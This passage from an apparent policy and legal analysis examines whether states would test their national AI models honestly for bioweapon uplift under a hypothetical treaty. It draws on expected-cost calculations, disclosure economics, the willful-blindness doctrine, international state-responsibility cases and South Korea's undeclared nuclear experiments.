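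The premise also depends on how a company releases its model. If anyone can download the model, a foreign government can remove the refusals and run its own trial. If the company only sells access over the internet, foreign testers usually get the version that refuses dangerous requests. WHO once depended on governments for news of outbreaks, but it now has other sources, so governments have less incentive to hide outbreaks. Outsiders have fewer independent sources of information about a closed model, at least until someone misuses it.

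### The expected cost of a test

A simple formula combines these considerations for a single decision by a state that must test one model under the hypothetical treaty. The values in the table are illustrative because nobody has measured them, and the unit of cost is arbitrary.

| Symbol | Meaning | Thorough test | Light test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k | Cost of the test | 2 | 0.5 |
| p | Chance that the model gives prohibited uplift | 0.3 | 0.3 |
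| d | Chance that the test finds uplift that exists | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| C | Cost to the state of the treaty duties | 100 | 100 |
| H | Harm to the state from uplift that nobody deals with | 40 | 40 |
| q | Chance that outsiders expose uplift the state has not reported | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| S | Sanction if they do | 100 | 100 |

The state pays k in every case. If the model gives no uplift, it pays nothing more. With probability p·d, uplift exists and the test finds it, so the state must carry out its duties at a cost of C. With probability p·(1−d), uplift exists and the test misses it. The state then suffers the harm H and runs a risk q of the sanction S, for an average cost of H + q·S. The expected cost is therefore

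k + p·d·C + p·(1−d)·(H + q·S).

With these values, missed uplift costs the state 40 + 0.2 × 100 = 60 on average, while uplift that it finds costs 100. The two tests compare as follows:

- Thorough test: 2 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 100 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 60 = 2 + 27 + 1.8 = 30.8
- Light test: 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 100 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 60 = 0.5 + 3 + 16.2 = 19.7

The light test saves the state 11.1. Only 1.5 of that comes from the lower cost of the test, and the other 9.6 comes from not finding uplift. Not testing would cost the state even less, 18, but this treaty requires a test.

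A better test turns some missed uplift into found uplift. Each time that happens, the state pays C instead of H + q·S. Leaving aside the price of the tests, light testing therefore pays whenever

C > H + q·S.

This condition does not depend on p, the chance of uplift, so a government that becomes more worried about a model gains no reason to test it thoroughly. Its gain from choosing the light test actually grows as p rises. Under these assumptions, the state would choose the thorough test only if H were more than about 86, over twice the value in the table.

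H counts only the harm to the state that runs the test. Suppose missed uplift also does 100 of harm to other countries, and leave out the sanction, since it deters the state but doesn't repair any harm. The total expected loss to the world is then 2 + 27 + 0.03 × 140 = 33.2 with the thorough test and 0.5 + 3 + 0.27 × 140 = 41.3 with the light one. The world is better off with the thorough test, but only the testing state can choose it, and that state does better with the light one.

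The formula simplifies by treating the state as a single decision-maker, ignoring false alarms, and assuming that the duties remove all the harm from uplift once the state finds it. It also describes one decision, although governments deal with each other for decades. *Reporting Infectious Diseases Truthfully to Reduce Public Psychological Panic* (He, 2023), a short conference abstract, reports that in a model of disease outbreaks, a country is more willing to report truthfully in an endlessly repeated game than in a single round. A state caught with uplift it had not reported might likewise lose its partners' trust on many later issues. This would make S larger, but it would help only to the extent that partners have some chance of finding out.

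### States that want to know for their own defense

The strongest objection to the argument is that governments badly want to know what a dangerous model can do. A health ministry that knew which viruses a model helped people build could stock vaccines and warn companies that make DNA to order. A cybersecurity agency could fix the software flaws that the model was good at exploiting, and an intelligence agency could exploit them. Several governments already fund bodies that test their own countries' models, which suggests that they have a use for the results. The fourth premise is therefore probably false as a general claim about capable states.

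But the need for defense gives the state a reason to know what its model can do without giving it a reason to tell anyone. Besides the two official tests, the state has a third option, which is to run the thorough test in secret and file a clean report whatever it finds. This concealment lets the state use the knowledge without taking on the duties.

Suppose that quiet knowledge halves the harm from uplift the secret test finds, so that H falls from 40 to 20 in those cases, and that the clean report costs nothing to file. If the chance of exposure and the sanction stay the same, the expected cost is

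2 + 0.27 × (20 + 0.2 × 100) + 0.03 × 60 = 2 + 10.8 + 1.8 = 14.6.

Secret testing gives the state a lower expected loss than either official test. Adding a real light test for show would raise that loss to about 16.8, because the test might officially find the uplift, but this is still less than 19.7. A government with a strong interest in its own defense would therefore test thoroughly in secret and lie about it.

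The natural response is to punish lying more severely. Suppose the treaty raises the sanction to 300 when outsiders can prove that the state knew, and leaves it at 100 when they cannot. The cost of secret testing becomes

2 + 0.27 × (20 + 0.2 × 300) + 0.03 × 60 = 2 + 21.6 + 1.8 = 25.4.

Under the heavier sanction, the state loses more by testing secretly than by running the light official test. Its loss from the light test is still 19.7, because a state that runs it usually has no knowledge for anyone to prove. The heavier sanction stops the state from lying but doesn't make it test honestly, since its loss from the thorough official test is still 30.8.

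| What the state does | Expected cost | Part of that cost that is harm at home |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough official test | 30.8 | 1.2 |
| Light official test | 19.7 | 10.8 |
| Secret thorough test, sanction of 100 | 14.6 | 6.6 |
| Secret thorough test, sanction of 300 for proven knowledge | 25.4 | 6.6 |

The last column gives the harm the state can expect to suffer from uplift. That harm rises from 6.6 to 10.8 when the state moves from concealment to light testing, because a government that doesn't know about a danger can't prepare for it. Heavier penalties for knowing about a danger can therefore lead a state to test lightly instead of concealing what it finds, which leaves its own citizens less safe.

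With these numbers, the state switches from secret to light testing once the sanction for proven knowledge passes about 194, nearly twice the ordinary one. The result does not depend much on how useful the knowledge is. Even if knowing let the state prevent all the harm at home in the cases it found, it would lose 20.0 by testing secretly under the heavier sanction, slightly more than by testing lightly. Deterring a state that valued the knowledge for other reasons, such as its own hacking operations, would take a heavier sanction.

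So the argument does not need the fourth premise in its original form. It works even if the knowledge is very useful to the state, provided that holding it is also dangerous enough.

### Why silence does not give the state away

Economists have studied a similar problem among companies that know more about their products than their customers do. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), argued that hiding bad news should not work, because buyers have reason to take a seller's silence as a sign of the worst.

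Their reasoning also applies to governments. Suppose four governments each have a conclusive test result. The first country's leading model has no effect on a novice's chances of success, and the other countries' models multiply them by 1.5, 2 and 3. If all four stay silent, their partners can only assume the average, which is about 1.9. The first two governments would look better if they published, so they do. The partners then assume an average of 2.5 for the remaining two, and the government whose result is 2 publishes as well. Only the government with the worst result stays silent, so everybody can infer that its result is the worst.

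This can happen only if the partners know that each government has a result, and if no government can fake one. Ronald Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), dropped the first assumption. If investors are unsure whether a manager has any information, a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news.

A government can hide a positive finding more safely when more governments really don't know whether their models give uplift. In a hypothetical group of 100 governments, 30 have a model that gives uplift. Half of those 30 and half of the other 70 have run a conclusive test, and those with clean results publish them. Of the 65 that stay silent, 50 have not tested and 15 are hiding a positive finding. Thirty of the 65 have a model that gives uplift, so silence should raise a partner's estimate of the chance that a government has such a model from 30% to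 46%. If only ten governments had tested, in the same proportions, 93 would be silent, and the estimate would rise only to 32%.

Under a treaty that requires reports, a state can't stay silent, but a clean report of unknown quality gives its partners little more information than silence would. A government that had tested thoroughly could try to stand out by publishing its methods, and its partners could then start to suspect governments that published none. This might work for the size of a trial, but it would work less well for elicitation, because a full account of how testers got dangerous help out of a model would also be a guide for attackers. Thorough testers therefore have a legitimate reason for secrecy, and light testers can give the same reason.

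### Rules that discourage looking

In Dye's model, chance determines who has information. A government can decide whether to get it, and the rules on disclosure affect that decision. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite, in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985), considered a seller whose buyers cannot see whether it has tested its product. If the law lets the seller hide bad results, testing can only help it, so buyers assume that a silent seller has tested the product and got a bad result. The seller therefore has to test and publish to avoid their suspicion. If the law requires sellers to publish any result they have, a law-abiding seller that stays silent has not tested. Buyers then treat the product as average, and the seller may prefer that to the risk of a bad result.

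Mandatory disclosure can produce less information than no rule. The hypothetical treaty has the same weakness, because it requires states to report positive findings but does not say how thoroughly they must test.

A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), compared two effects of requiring companies to disclose product risks. Customers are better off when a company must disclose what it already knows, but companies gather more information when they can keep bad results to themselves. Either effect can be larger. The conflict disappears if the company is strictly liable, meaning that it must pay for the harm its product causes whether or not it was careless, because it then gains nothing by hiding the risk. The equivalent for a state would be duties or sanctions that did not depend on what it had found.

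Strict liability can discourage an organization from looking for wrongdoing when the search also creates evidence of it. In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994), Jennifer Arlen examined companies that are liable for their employees' crimes. Monitoring employees lowers a company's expected fines by deterring some crimes, but raises them by making the authorities more likely to learn of the crimes that still occur. If the second effect is larger, the company saves money by monitoring less, and a higher fine can strengthen that incentive.

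A secret test would put a government in a similar position. The test helps it prevent harm but also leaves behind reports and scientists who know what is in them. Suppose the sanction stays at 100 for everyone, but a secret positive finding doubles the chance of exposure from 0.2 to 0.4. The expected loss from secret testing is then 2 + 0.27 × (20 + 0.4 × 100) + 0.03 × 60 = 20.0, slightly more than the 19.7 for light testing. A government that feared leaks might therefore choose not to know, even if the treaty punished lying and ignorance equally.

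## Willful blindness in criminal law and in the law of states

Staying ignorant protects a government only if the law accepts ignorance as a defense. National courts often reject that defense from individuals under the doctrine of willful blindness. International courts have said much less about whether states can use it, and the answer depends on the wording of the treaty's obligations.

### The doctrine in national courts

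In the leading American case, a stranger called Ray asked a man named Jewell in a Tijuana bar whether he wanted to buy marijuana, then offered him $100 to drive a car into the United States. The car had 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment behind the rear seat. Jewell testified that he did not know about the drugs. Some evidence suggested that this was literally true, because he knew of the compartment but had deliberately avoided finding out what was in it.

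The charges in *United States v. Jewell* (1976) required the defendant to have acted "knowingly". Nine of the 13 Ninth Circuit judges upheld his conviction, reasoning that deliberate ignorance is as culpable as knowledge and that people ordinarily claim to know things they are not certain of. They added that if deliberate ignorance were a defense, drug traffickers "would make the most of it".

The judges relied on section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute drafted as a template for state legislatures. Under that section, a person knows a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe that it does not. Anthony Kennedy, then a circuit judge, dissented because the trial judge had explained neither half of this test to the jury. Kennedy wrote that a child whose mother gives him a gift-wrapped package in Mexico may decide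 to take it home without learning what is inside, but he is innocent unless he is aware of a high probability that it contains drugs.

English judges call willful blindness "blind-eye knowledge", after Admiral Nelson, who put his telescope to his blind eye at the Battle of Copenhagen. The House of Lords considered it in an insurance dispute over the *Star Sea*, a ship that caught fire in 1990. The insurers could refuse to pay if the owners had been party to sending an unseaworthy ship to sea. They argued that the owners had turned a blind eye to the master's incompetence and to faulty dampers that contributed to the loss.

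The insurers lost in the House of Lords in *Manifest Shipping Company Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Company Ltd (Star Sea)* (2001). Lord Clyde held that blind-eye knowledge requires at least a suspicion of the truth and a conscious reason for not looking into it, and nobody had shown that the owners suspected either problem. Lord Scott, quoted in the case digest *Manifest Shipping Co Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Co Ltd and Others*, described blind-eye knowledge as a combination of suspicion and a decision not to take any step to confirm it.

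Suspicion is a lower standard than awareness of a high probability, but later judges have made it harder to meet. Conventus Law (2019) reports that one court, citing the English case *Group Seven*, required the suspicion to be firmly grounded and about specific facts. Under that test, a minister's general worry that advanced AI may be dangerous would not be enough, but a report that a particular model had outscored specialist virologists might be.

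### The fryer and the lawyer

The case closest to weapons testing is a patent case about a deep fryer. The French company SEB sold a successful fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, was developing a fryer for one of SEB's American competitors. It bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, where the product carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except its appearance. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether it had the right to sell its design, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and wrote that Pentalpha's fryer infringed none of the patents he had found.

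SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing its customers to infringe the patent. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc., et al. v. SEB S. A* (2011), named after Pentalpha's parent company, the justices held that this kind of liability requires knowledge of the infringement, but eight of the nine held that willful blindness counts as knowledge. It has two requirements:

1. The defendant must believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists.
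2. The defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact.

The justices rejected the lower court's looser test, under which deliberate indifference to a known risk was enough. But they found that a jury could easily have concluded that Pentalpha met the stricter test. Its chief executive held many US patents and knew that products made for foreign markets usually carry no US markings. The justices could think of no motive for keeping the lawyer uninformed except "to manufacture a claim of plausible deniability".

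A government can withhold what its testing institute most needs, as Pentalpha did with its lawyer, even though the experts in both cases are competent. Suppose a ministry knows that the national champion keeps a version of its model without refusals, but sends the institute only the public version, without the software tools that an attacker might connect to it. The institute's scientists work honestly, but the model refuses most of their requests, so they report no cause for concern.

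The comparison has limits. Pentalpha could easily have told its lawyer the truth and had no good reason not to, whereas a ministry could claim that it feared somebody would steal the unrestricted model. On the other hand, Pentalpha's lawyer didn't know that information was being withheld, while the institute's scientists almost certainly would. If they asked for the unrestricted model in writing, the ministry's refusal would be good evidence that it had acted deliberately.

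### Whether declining to test counts as deliberate action

A court has less basis for finding willful blindness when a government never commissions a test. The U.S. Supreme Court faulted the lower court's test for not requiring "active efforts" to avoid knowledge, a phrase that, read literally, excludes doing nothing. But the Court described its two requirements as shared by the federal appeals courts, and one formulation it cited covers a defendant who "intentionally failed to investigate" suspicious facts.

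Other judges have gone further. The court in *United States v. Fofanah* held that prosecutors do not have to show that the defendant took affirmative steps to avoid the truth, only that the defendant was aware of a high probability of the fact in question and consciously decided to act without confirming it. The law firm Skadden (2016) quotes Judge Richard Posner's view that a failure to ask questions can be "a ducking of responsibility, a violation of duty", and so perhaps equivalent to evasive action. *The Willful Blindness Doctrine* finds that judges often do not resolve whether merely failing to inquire is enough. It recommends that they narrow the doctrine significantly or, better, suspend it until research shows that it can be applied accurately and fairly.

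In the 1935 English case *The Gloria*, Mr Justice Branson thought a court might properly treat a shipowner as party to the fault if he has reason to believe that his ship is unseaworthy and deliberately avoids an examination that would turn the belief into knowledge. He did not think the same of an owner who merely fails to take precautions against the possibility. A ministry that receives a warning about a particular model, discusses testing it and decides not to resembles the first owner. A ministry that has no testing program and has never thought about one resembles the second, however imprudent it is.

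Posner's remark suggests that the second ministry's position would change if it had a duty to ask, because not asking would then breach that duty. Willful blindness does not create such a duty, so another rule would have to.

Prosecutors have a lighter burden on motive. According to the Ninth Circuit's *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, a model jury instruction with commentary, they do not have to prove that the defendant's reason for staying ignorant was to have a defense. The commentary adds that a judge may tell jurors that a person who failed to investigate out of concern for safety did not act deliberately. A government could similarly claim that it avoided a laboratory trial for safety reasons, because the trial would teach beginners to build viruses. The claim would be weak if the government could have used a harmless virus, as Hong and colleagues did.

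### Whether the willfully blind are as culpable as those who know

Courts usually justify the doctrine as the *Jewell* majority did, by asserting that willfully blind people are as blameworthy as people who know. Legal philosophers call this the equal culpability thesis. Alexander Sarch observes in *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant* (2019) that courts often invoke the thesis but rarely examine it.

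*Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis* (Husak and Callender, 1994) defines willful ignorance more carefully than most courts do. The person must have a well-founded suspicion, must have reliable, quick and ordinary means of learning the truth, and must avoid using them in order to keep a defense against blame or liability. This is close to strategic ignorance but narrower. A government that skipped an uplift trial requiring months and hundreds of participants might not be willfully ignorant in this sense, because such a trial is neither quick nor ordinary. Asking a company for the version of a model without refusals, however, is a quick and ordinary way to learn more.

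Husak and Callender reject the high-probability requirement. In their example, a stranger offers two American tourists $100 each to carry a suitcase home, will not discuss the contents, and promises only that one of the two suitcases is empty. Neither tourist can think it highly probable that his suitcase contains drugs. With three tourists and two empty suitcases, each should think it more likely than not that his is empty. Husak and Callender would still call the tourists in both versions willfully ignorant.

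Their view suits governments better than the Supreme Court's does, because a government often faces a danger that is uncertain but very grave. The state in the earlier calculation put the chance of uplift at 30%. That is hardly a high probability, so under *Global-Tech* the state could refuse to test without being willfully blind, even though a 30% chance that a model helps novices build a virus is a strong reason to test it.

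The article also argues that willful ignorance is not always a kind of knowledge. In one example, Smith and Jones each have a gem that they correctly believe is a diamond, based on the same inconclusive evidence. Jones also has a ruby and knows that scratching it with the gem would settle the matter, but he does not want to find out. Smith does not know that his gem is a diamond, and neither does Jones, because refusing a test adds nothing to his evidence. Similarly, a rich government that declines to run a trial has no more evidence about its model than a poor government that cannot afford one.

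If some willfully ignorant people lack knowledge, a court needs another reason to convict them under a law that requires knowledge. Husak and Callender think the only plausible reason is that these people are as blameworthy as those who know, but they dismiss this comparison as irrelevant. They object that such convictions infringe the principle of legality, under which the state may punish only what the law has already made a crime.

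Kennedy, by then a Supreme Court justice, raised a similar objection in his *Global-Tech* dissent. He wrote that willful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not broaden a prohibition by analogy. He also doubted that the two are equally culpable, and asked whether a lawyer who avoids learning that a client is lying in court is as culpable as one who knowingly arranges the lie.

The legality objection is especially strong for treaties, because a state is generally bound only by what it has accepted. If negotiators considered "should have known" but chose "knowingly", a tribunal that read "knowingly" to include "should have known" would be binding states to a standard their negotiators had rejected.

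In *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* (2014), Sarch defends a more limited version of the thesis, based on a duty of reasonable investigation. He rejects the broad version that many courts use and several narrower ones, including Husak's. Webster, in *How to Theorise about the Criminal Law*, summarizes Sarch's later account, which holds that, other things being equal, a willfully ignorant person who is culpable enough for breaching a duty to inform herself is as culpable as a person who knows.

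On Sarch's account, the rich government seems worse than the poor one, despite having the same evidence, because it could reasonably have investigated. But this explanation works only if governments have a duty to investigate, and existing weapons treaties contain no express duty to test AI models.

### How much fault a treaty breach requires

Under international law, a state can often be responsible for a breach regardless of what it knew. The articles on state responsibility adopted in 2001 by the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, contain no general requirement of fault. A state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations, and the obligation determines whether knowledge or carelessness matters. How far ignorance would protect a state under a ban on weapons assistance would therefore depend on the ban's wording.

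| What the ban requires of the state | Whether ignorance helps the state |
|---|---|
| Ensure that no domestic model gives prohibited uplift | No |
| Make reasonable efforts to prevent such uplift | Only if the ignorance was itself reasonable |
| Do not knowingly allow such uplift | Yes, unless the state was willfully blind |
| Restrict a model after a positive finding | Yes, and probably even if the state was willfully blind |

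The last row describes the simple hypothetical treaty. A tribunal might treat a willfully blind state as if it knew about uplift, but the treaty's trigger is a test result, and there would still be none. Other parties could reply that a state that avoids the result is not performing the treaty in good faith, as the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires. The argument is reasonable, but good faith is a very general standard that does not specify how large a trial should have been.

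### Article 16 and help to another state

Article 16 of the commission's articles does require knowledge. A state that aids or assists another state in a wrongful act is responsible if it knows the circumstances of the act and if the act would also have been wrongful had the assisting state committed it. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, held in 2007 that the article reflects customary law, so it binds states without a treaty.

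Article 16 covers help to states but not to private groups. It would not apply if terrorists used a national champion's model to make a pathogen, but it might if a foreign government's secret weapons program used the model.

Moynihan (2016) gives the fullest discussion of knowledge under this article in *Aiding and Assisting*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House that deals mainly with armed conflict and counterterrorism. Moynihan concludes that actual or near-certain knowledge is enough, but that constructive knowledge, which the law assigns to someone who should have known, is not. When governments commented on the draft, the Netherlands proposed adding "or should have known". The commission did not adopt the proposal, and other states argued for a stricter requirement.

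Willful blindness lies between the two, and Moynihan thinks it satisfies Article 16. In her account, a state is willfully blind if it deliberately tries to avoid learning of illegality despite credible evidence. She would count court judgments, fact-finding reports and independent monitors on the ground as credible sources. For an AI model, the nearest equivalents would be a published trial or a warning from another country's testing institute. But Moynihan cautions that a particular state may not have information that is public, and that what one party calls clear evidence may be in dispute.

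Neither the article nor the commission's commentary mentions willful blindness. Moynihan draws on other scholars and on English and American criminal law, and acknowledges that there is little case law. Her conclusion is therefore an informed opinion about what a court would do.

She also concludes that Article 16 imposes no duty to make enquiries. Such a duty would belong with a "should have known" standard, whereas willful blindness applies to a state that deliberately avoided knowing. As an analogy, she cites the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which distinguished commanders who deliberately refrained from finding out about crimes from those who negligently failed to. The two ideas overlap in practice, because a court may decide that a state which made no enquiries despite credible evidence was willfully blind.

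Article 16 would seldom apply to a government that merely lets a company sell its model, even a willfully blind one. The traditional view is that omissions do not count as assistance. Moynihan also thinks, on balance, that the assisting state must intend to facilitate the wrongful act, although scholars disagree. A government that wants its national champion to earn money usually has no such intention. One that arranged for an ally's weapons laboratory to get the model would be much more likely to fall under Article 16.

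### What a state should have known

Rules about harm that starts on a state's own territory fit AI testing better. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers in the Corfu Channel and killed more than 40 sailors. Albania denied knowing about the mines. In its 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment, the ICJ refused to presume that a state knows about every unlawful act on territory it controls. But it allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, because a victim can rarely collect direct proof inside another country. Albania had been watching the channel closely, and its lookouts would have noticed anyone laying the mines, so the court inferred that Albania knew about them and held it responsible for failing to warn the ships.

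This reasoning works best against concealment. Unlike minelaying, which lookouts can see, uplift can't be detected without a test, so a court can seldom infer that an untested model's government must have known about it. Another passage is more useful against strategic ignorance. The court held that a state asked to explain an unlawful act on its territory cannot simply plead ignorance, and may have to describe how it used its means of inquiry. A government that claimed to have no finding of uplift might similarly have to explain what tests it ran.

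In the *Bosnian Genocide* judgment of 2007, the ICJ applied two standards of knowledge to the Srebrenica massacre. Serbia could be complicit only if its authorities knew at the time that genocide was about to happen or under way, and the court found no conclusive proof that they did. But a state's duty to prevent genocide begins when it learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk, and the court found that Serbia had breached that duty.

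In the 2007 Bosnian Genocide case, the International Court of Justice held that a state's duty to prevent genocide begins when the state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. A treaty that requires states to prevent weapons uplift could use the same standard, so that a government would gain nothing by avoiding a fact it should normally have learned. This is the most promising precedent for such a treaty, but the court limited it in two ways. It said it was interpreting the Genocide Convention, not setting a rule for every treaty with a duty to prevent. It also held that a state breaches this duty only if genocide actually takes place. Under a treaty that copied this approach, a state that never tested its models would not be in breach until somebody used one in an attack.

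In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained to the ICJ about a mill that Uruguay had authorized on the river between them. States have a duty of due diligence, meaning that they must make reasonable efforts to prevent harm from within their jurisdiction. The court held that general international law requires an environmental impact assessment when a planned industrial activity may do significant harm across a border. A state that did not assess such a project would breach its duty of due diligence by remaining ignorant of the risk.

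But the court found no general rule on what an assessment must contain, so it left each state to decide, taking into account the size of the project, its likely harm and the need for due diligence. A government that ran a two-day red-team exercise could therefore claim to have assessed its model, and the other side would have to show that two days was too little for a danger of that size. The rule also comes from environmental law, and a court would have to extend it considerably to cover AI, because a model, unlike a mill that pollutes a river, does harm only when somebody misuses it.

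The Arms Trade Treaty, which has governed transfers of conventional arms such as tanks and rifles since 2014, combines a ban that depends on knowledge with a duty to check. Under Article 6, a party may not authorize a transfer if it knows that the arms would be used for genocide or certain other crimes. That rule alone would give exporting states a reason not to ask about their customers. But when Article 6 does not forbid an export, Article 7 requires the exporting state to assess beforehand the risk that the arms will contribute to serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, and to refuse if the risk is overriding. Governments that joined the treaty have therefore accepted a duty to check before they approve a national industry's sales, though each still judges the risk for itself.

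### Whose knowledge counts

Suppose a scientist at a government testing institute has run a small pilot with worrying results. An engineer at the national champion knows that the version of its model without refusals gives far better answers than the one the institute used. The minister has heard neither fact and signs a declaration that the state has found no prohibited uplift.

The scientist's knowledge probably counts as the state's. Moynihan argues that a state has the relevant knowledge if someone whose acts are legally attributable to it does, and this includes government employees acting in their official role. On this view, the state whose intelligence agency kept its hacking tests secret knew about the uplift, even though its ministers did not.

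The commission's commentary on Article 16 suggests a narrower rule, because it requires awareness in the particular organ or agency that provides the assistance. If the trade ministry licensed the model and only the intelligence agency knew of the danger, the government could argue that the ministry lacked the required awareness. Accepting that argument would reward governments for not sharing information between agencies, so drafters have good reason to exclude it.

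Private companies are not normally part of the state, so the engineer's knowledge would not usually count as the state's. The commission's articles make exceptions for a company that exercises governmental authority under national law or acts under the state's direction or control. A developer that carries out the official test on the government's behalf might fall under one of them. If so, everything the developer knew could count as the government's knowledge, even if the government had left the test to the developer in order to learn less.

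A court might still conclude that nobody knew about uplift, because the scientist and the engineer each had only an ambiguous piece of evidence. American courts have disagreed about whether to add such pieces together. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court upheld a bank's conviction for failing to report a customer's large cash withdrawals, and approved a jury instruction that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew. In a 2010 fraud case, the D.C. Circuit refused to combine employees' knowledge. International law has no clear rule on this. The problem matters less under a "should have known" standard, because a careful government would have put the pieces together.

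### Three states and the standards that catch them

Three hypothetical states show where the standards differ. Each has a national champion AI company whose new model has outscored specialist virologists on a published question set, and each government privately estimates a 30% chance that the model provides prohibited uplift. The first state never tests the model. The second tests only the public version, which refuses dangerous requests, although the company has offered the unrestricted one. The third begins a trial but stops it after worrying pilot results.

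The pilot has 20 people in each group. Two succeed without the model and six succeed with it, a difference of 20 percentage points. In the earlier example, a trial of this size needed about 22 points for statistical significance, so the government can truthfully report that it has found no significant effect. But suppose past trials have established that 10% of novices succeed unaided, and that the model either has no effect or doubles this rate. Six successes and 14 failures are then

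(0.20/0.10)⁶ × (0.80/0.90)¹⁴ = 64 × 0.192 ≈ 12.3

times as likely if the model doubles the rate as if it has no effect. An official who began at 30% should now put the chance of a doubling at

(0.3 × 12.3) / (0.3 × 12.3 + 0.7) ≈ 84%.

Willful blindness is easiest to establish for the third state, because its officials have grounds to believe uplift is highly probable and stopping the trial is deliberate. The main difficulty is that the doctrine depends on what people actually believe. A minister who reads only the words "no significant effect" may sincerely think the model is safe, and a court would then have to ask what the scientists believed and whether their beliefs count.

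The second state has also acted deliberately, much as Pentalpha did, but a 30% chance probably falls short of the Supreme Court's first requirement. The House of Lords required only suspicion, and the state's suspicion is about a specific model and based on a specific score, so it may well have blind-eye knowledge. The first state has done nothing, so the answer depends on whether it considered a test. If the cabinet discussed one and rejected it because of the treaty duties, the state resembles the shipowner in *The Gloria* who deliberately refrained from an examination. If nobody raised the subject, neither version of the doctrine applies.

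Under the *Bosnian Genocide* standard, all three states should normally have learned of the risk, since the question-set score was public and any competent tester knows that attackers can get around refusals. On the court's reasoning, however, they would be responsible only if someone went on to cause the harm. A duty simply to assess the model in advance, like the one in *Pulp Mills*, applies before anyone is hurt. The first state clearly breached such a duty because it assessed nothing, but the other two can present their weak tests as the assessment.

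| Standard | Never tests | Tests only the refusing version | Stops after the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willful blindness (*Global-Tech*) | No | Probably not | Probably |
| Blind-eye knowledge (*Star Sea*) | Only if it considered a test and refused | Probably | Yes |
| Should normally have known (*Bosnian Genocide*) | Yes, but only after harm | Yes, but only after harm | Yes, but only after harm |
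| Bare duty to assess in advance (*Pulp Mills*) | Yes | Perhaps not | Perhaps not |

The doctrine of willful blindness creates the most legal risk for the state that has learned the most. A government lawyer who knew only that doctrine would advise ministers not to start the pilot and, if the subject had to come up, to keep it out of the cabinet minutes. The other two standards do not reward a state for stopping its inquiries earlier, but one applies too late and the other sets few requirements for quality.

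Any of these standards also needs someone to apply it. Neither the United States nor China currently accepts the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction, so unless a treaty gave a court or another body the power to decide, the governments with the leading AI companies could dispute what they should have known without having to accept a ruling.

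## Thin self-reporting under the nuclear, chemical and biological treaties

Courts have rarely had to decide what a government should have known about a weapon. But governments have reported on their own nuclear, chemical and biological activities for decades, and many of those reports left out a great deal. Some governments hid what they knew, others relied on rules that let them report very little, and South Korea's government said it had not known what its own scientists were doing.

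### South Korea's undeclared experiments

South Korea's safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has been in force since 1975. Such agreements require a government to report the nuclear material in its country and how it is used, so that the IAEA can check that the state does not divert any to weapons. But inspectors mainly visited places the state had declared, so an unreported experiment could easily go unnoticed.

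In February 2004, South Korea brought into force an Additional Protocol, which requires a state to declare more of its nuclear work and lets inspectors visit more places, including undeclared ones at short notice. In its first declaration under the protocol that August, South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI), a government laboratory, had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. It said the government had discovered this only in June.

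The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) describes this and three other undeclared activities:

| Activity | Date | Amount | How the IAEA learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical enrichment | 1979–1981 | 700 g of uranium powder, barely enriched | It asked about information in open sources |
| Plutonium separation | 1982 | About 0.7 g of plutonium in the irradiated fuel, of which South Korea thought less than 40 mg reached the final solution | Its inspectors found particles in 1997 |
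| Production of uranium metal | 1980s | About 154 kg | South Korea disclosed it during the inspections of 2004 |
| Laser enrichment | 2000 | 200 mg, enriched to 10% on average and up to 77% | South Korea reported it with its new declaration |

These amounts were far too small for a weapon. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and 0.7 grams is less than a ten-thousandth of that.

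The IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of member states, said the case showed how useful the Additional Protocol was (IAEA, 2004). That is fair for the laser experiments, but the protocol deserves less credit for the plutonium. Inspectors had taken samples from a shielded chamber in Seoul and found two particles that matched nothing South Korea had declared. The technique was fairly new, so the IAEA was cautious about the result until a second set of samples confirmed it in 2003. South Korea admitted the experiment in March 2004, about six weeks after the protocol took effect but before it had filed the new declaration the protocol required.

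### What the South Korean government knew

South Korea said its government had neither known about nor authorized the experiments. Its ambassador to the IAEA told reporters that some ambitious scientists "went a little bit further without any authorization of the government", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pattern Seen in S. Korea*. Its denial is plausible. South Korea told inspectors that only KAERI's president had approved the laser experiments. In the same article, Kang Jung Min, a nuclear policy analyst in Seoul, said many of the country's nuclear researchers wanted to work on enrichment and plutonium separation and resented the restrictions that stopped them.

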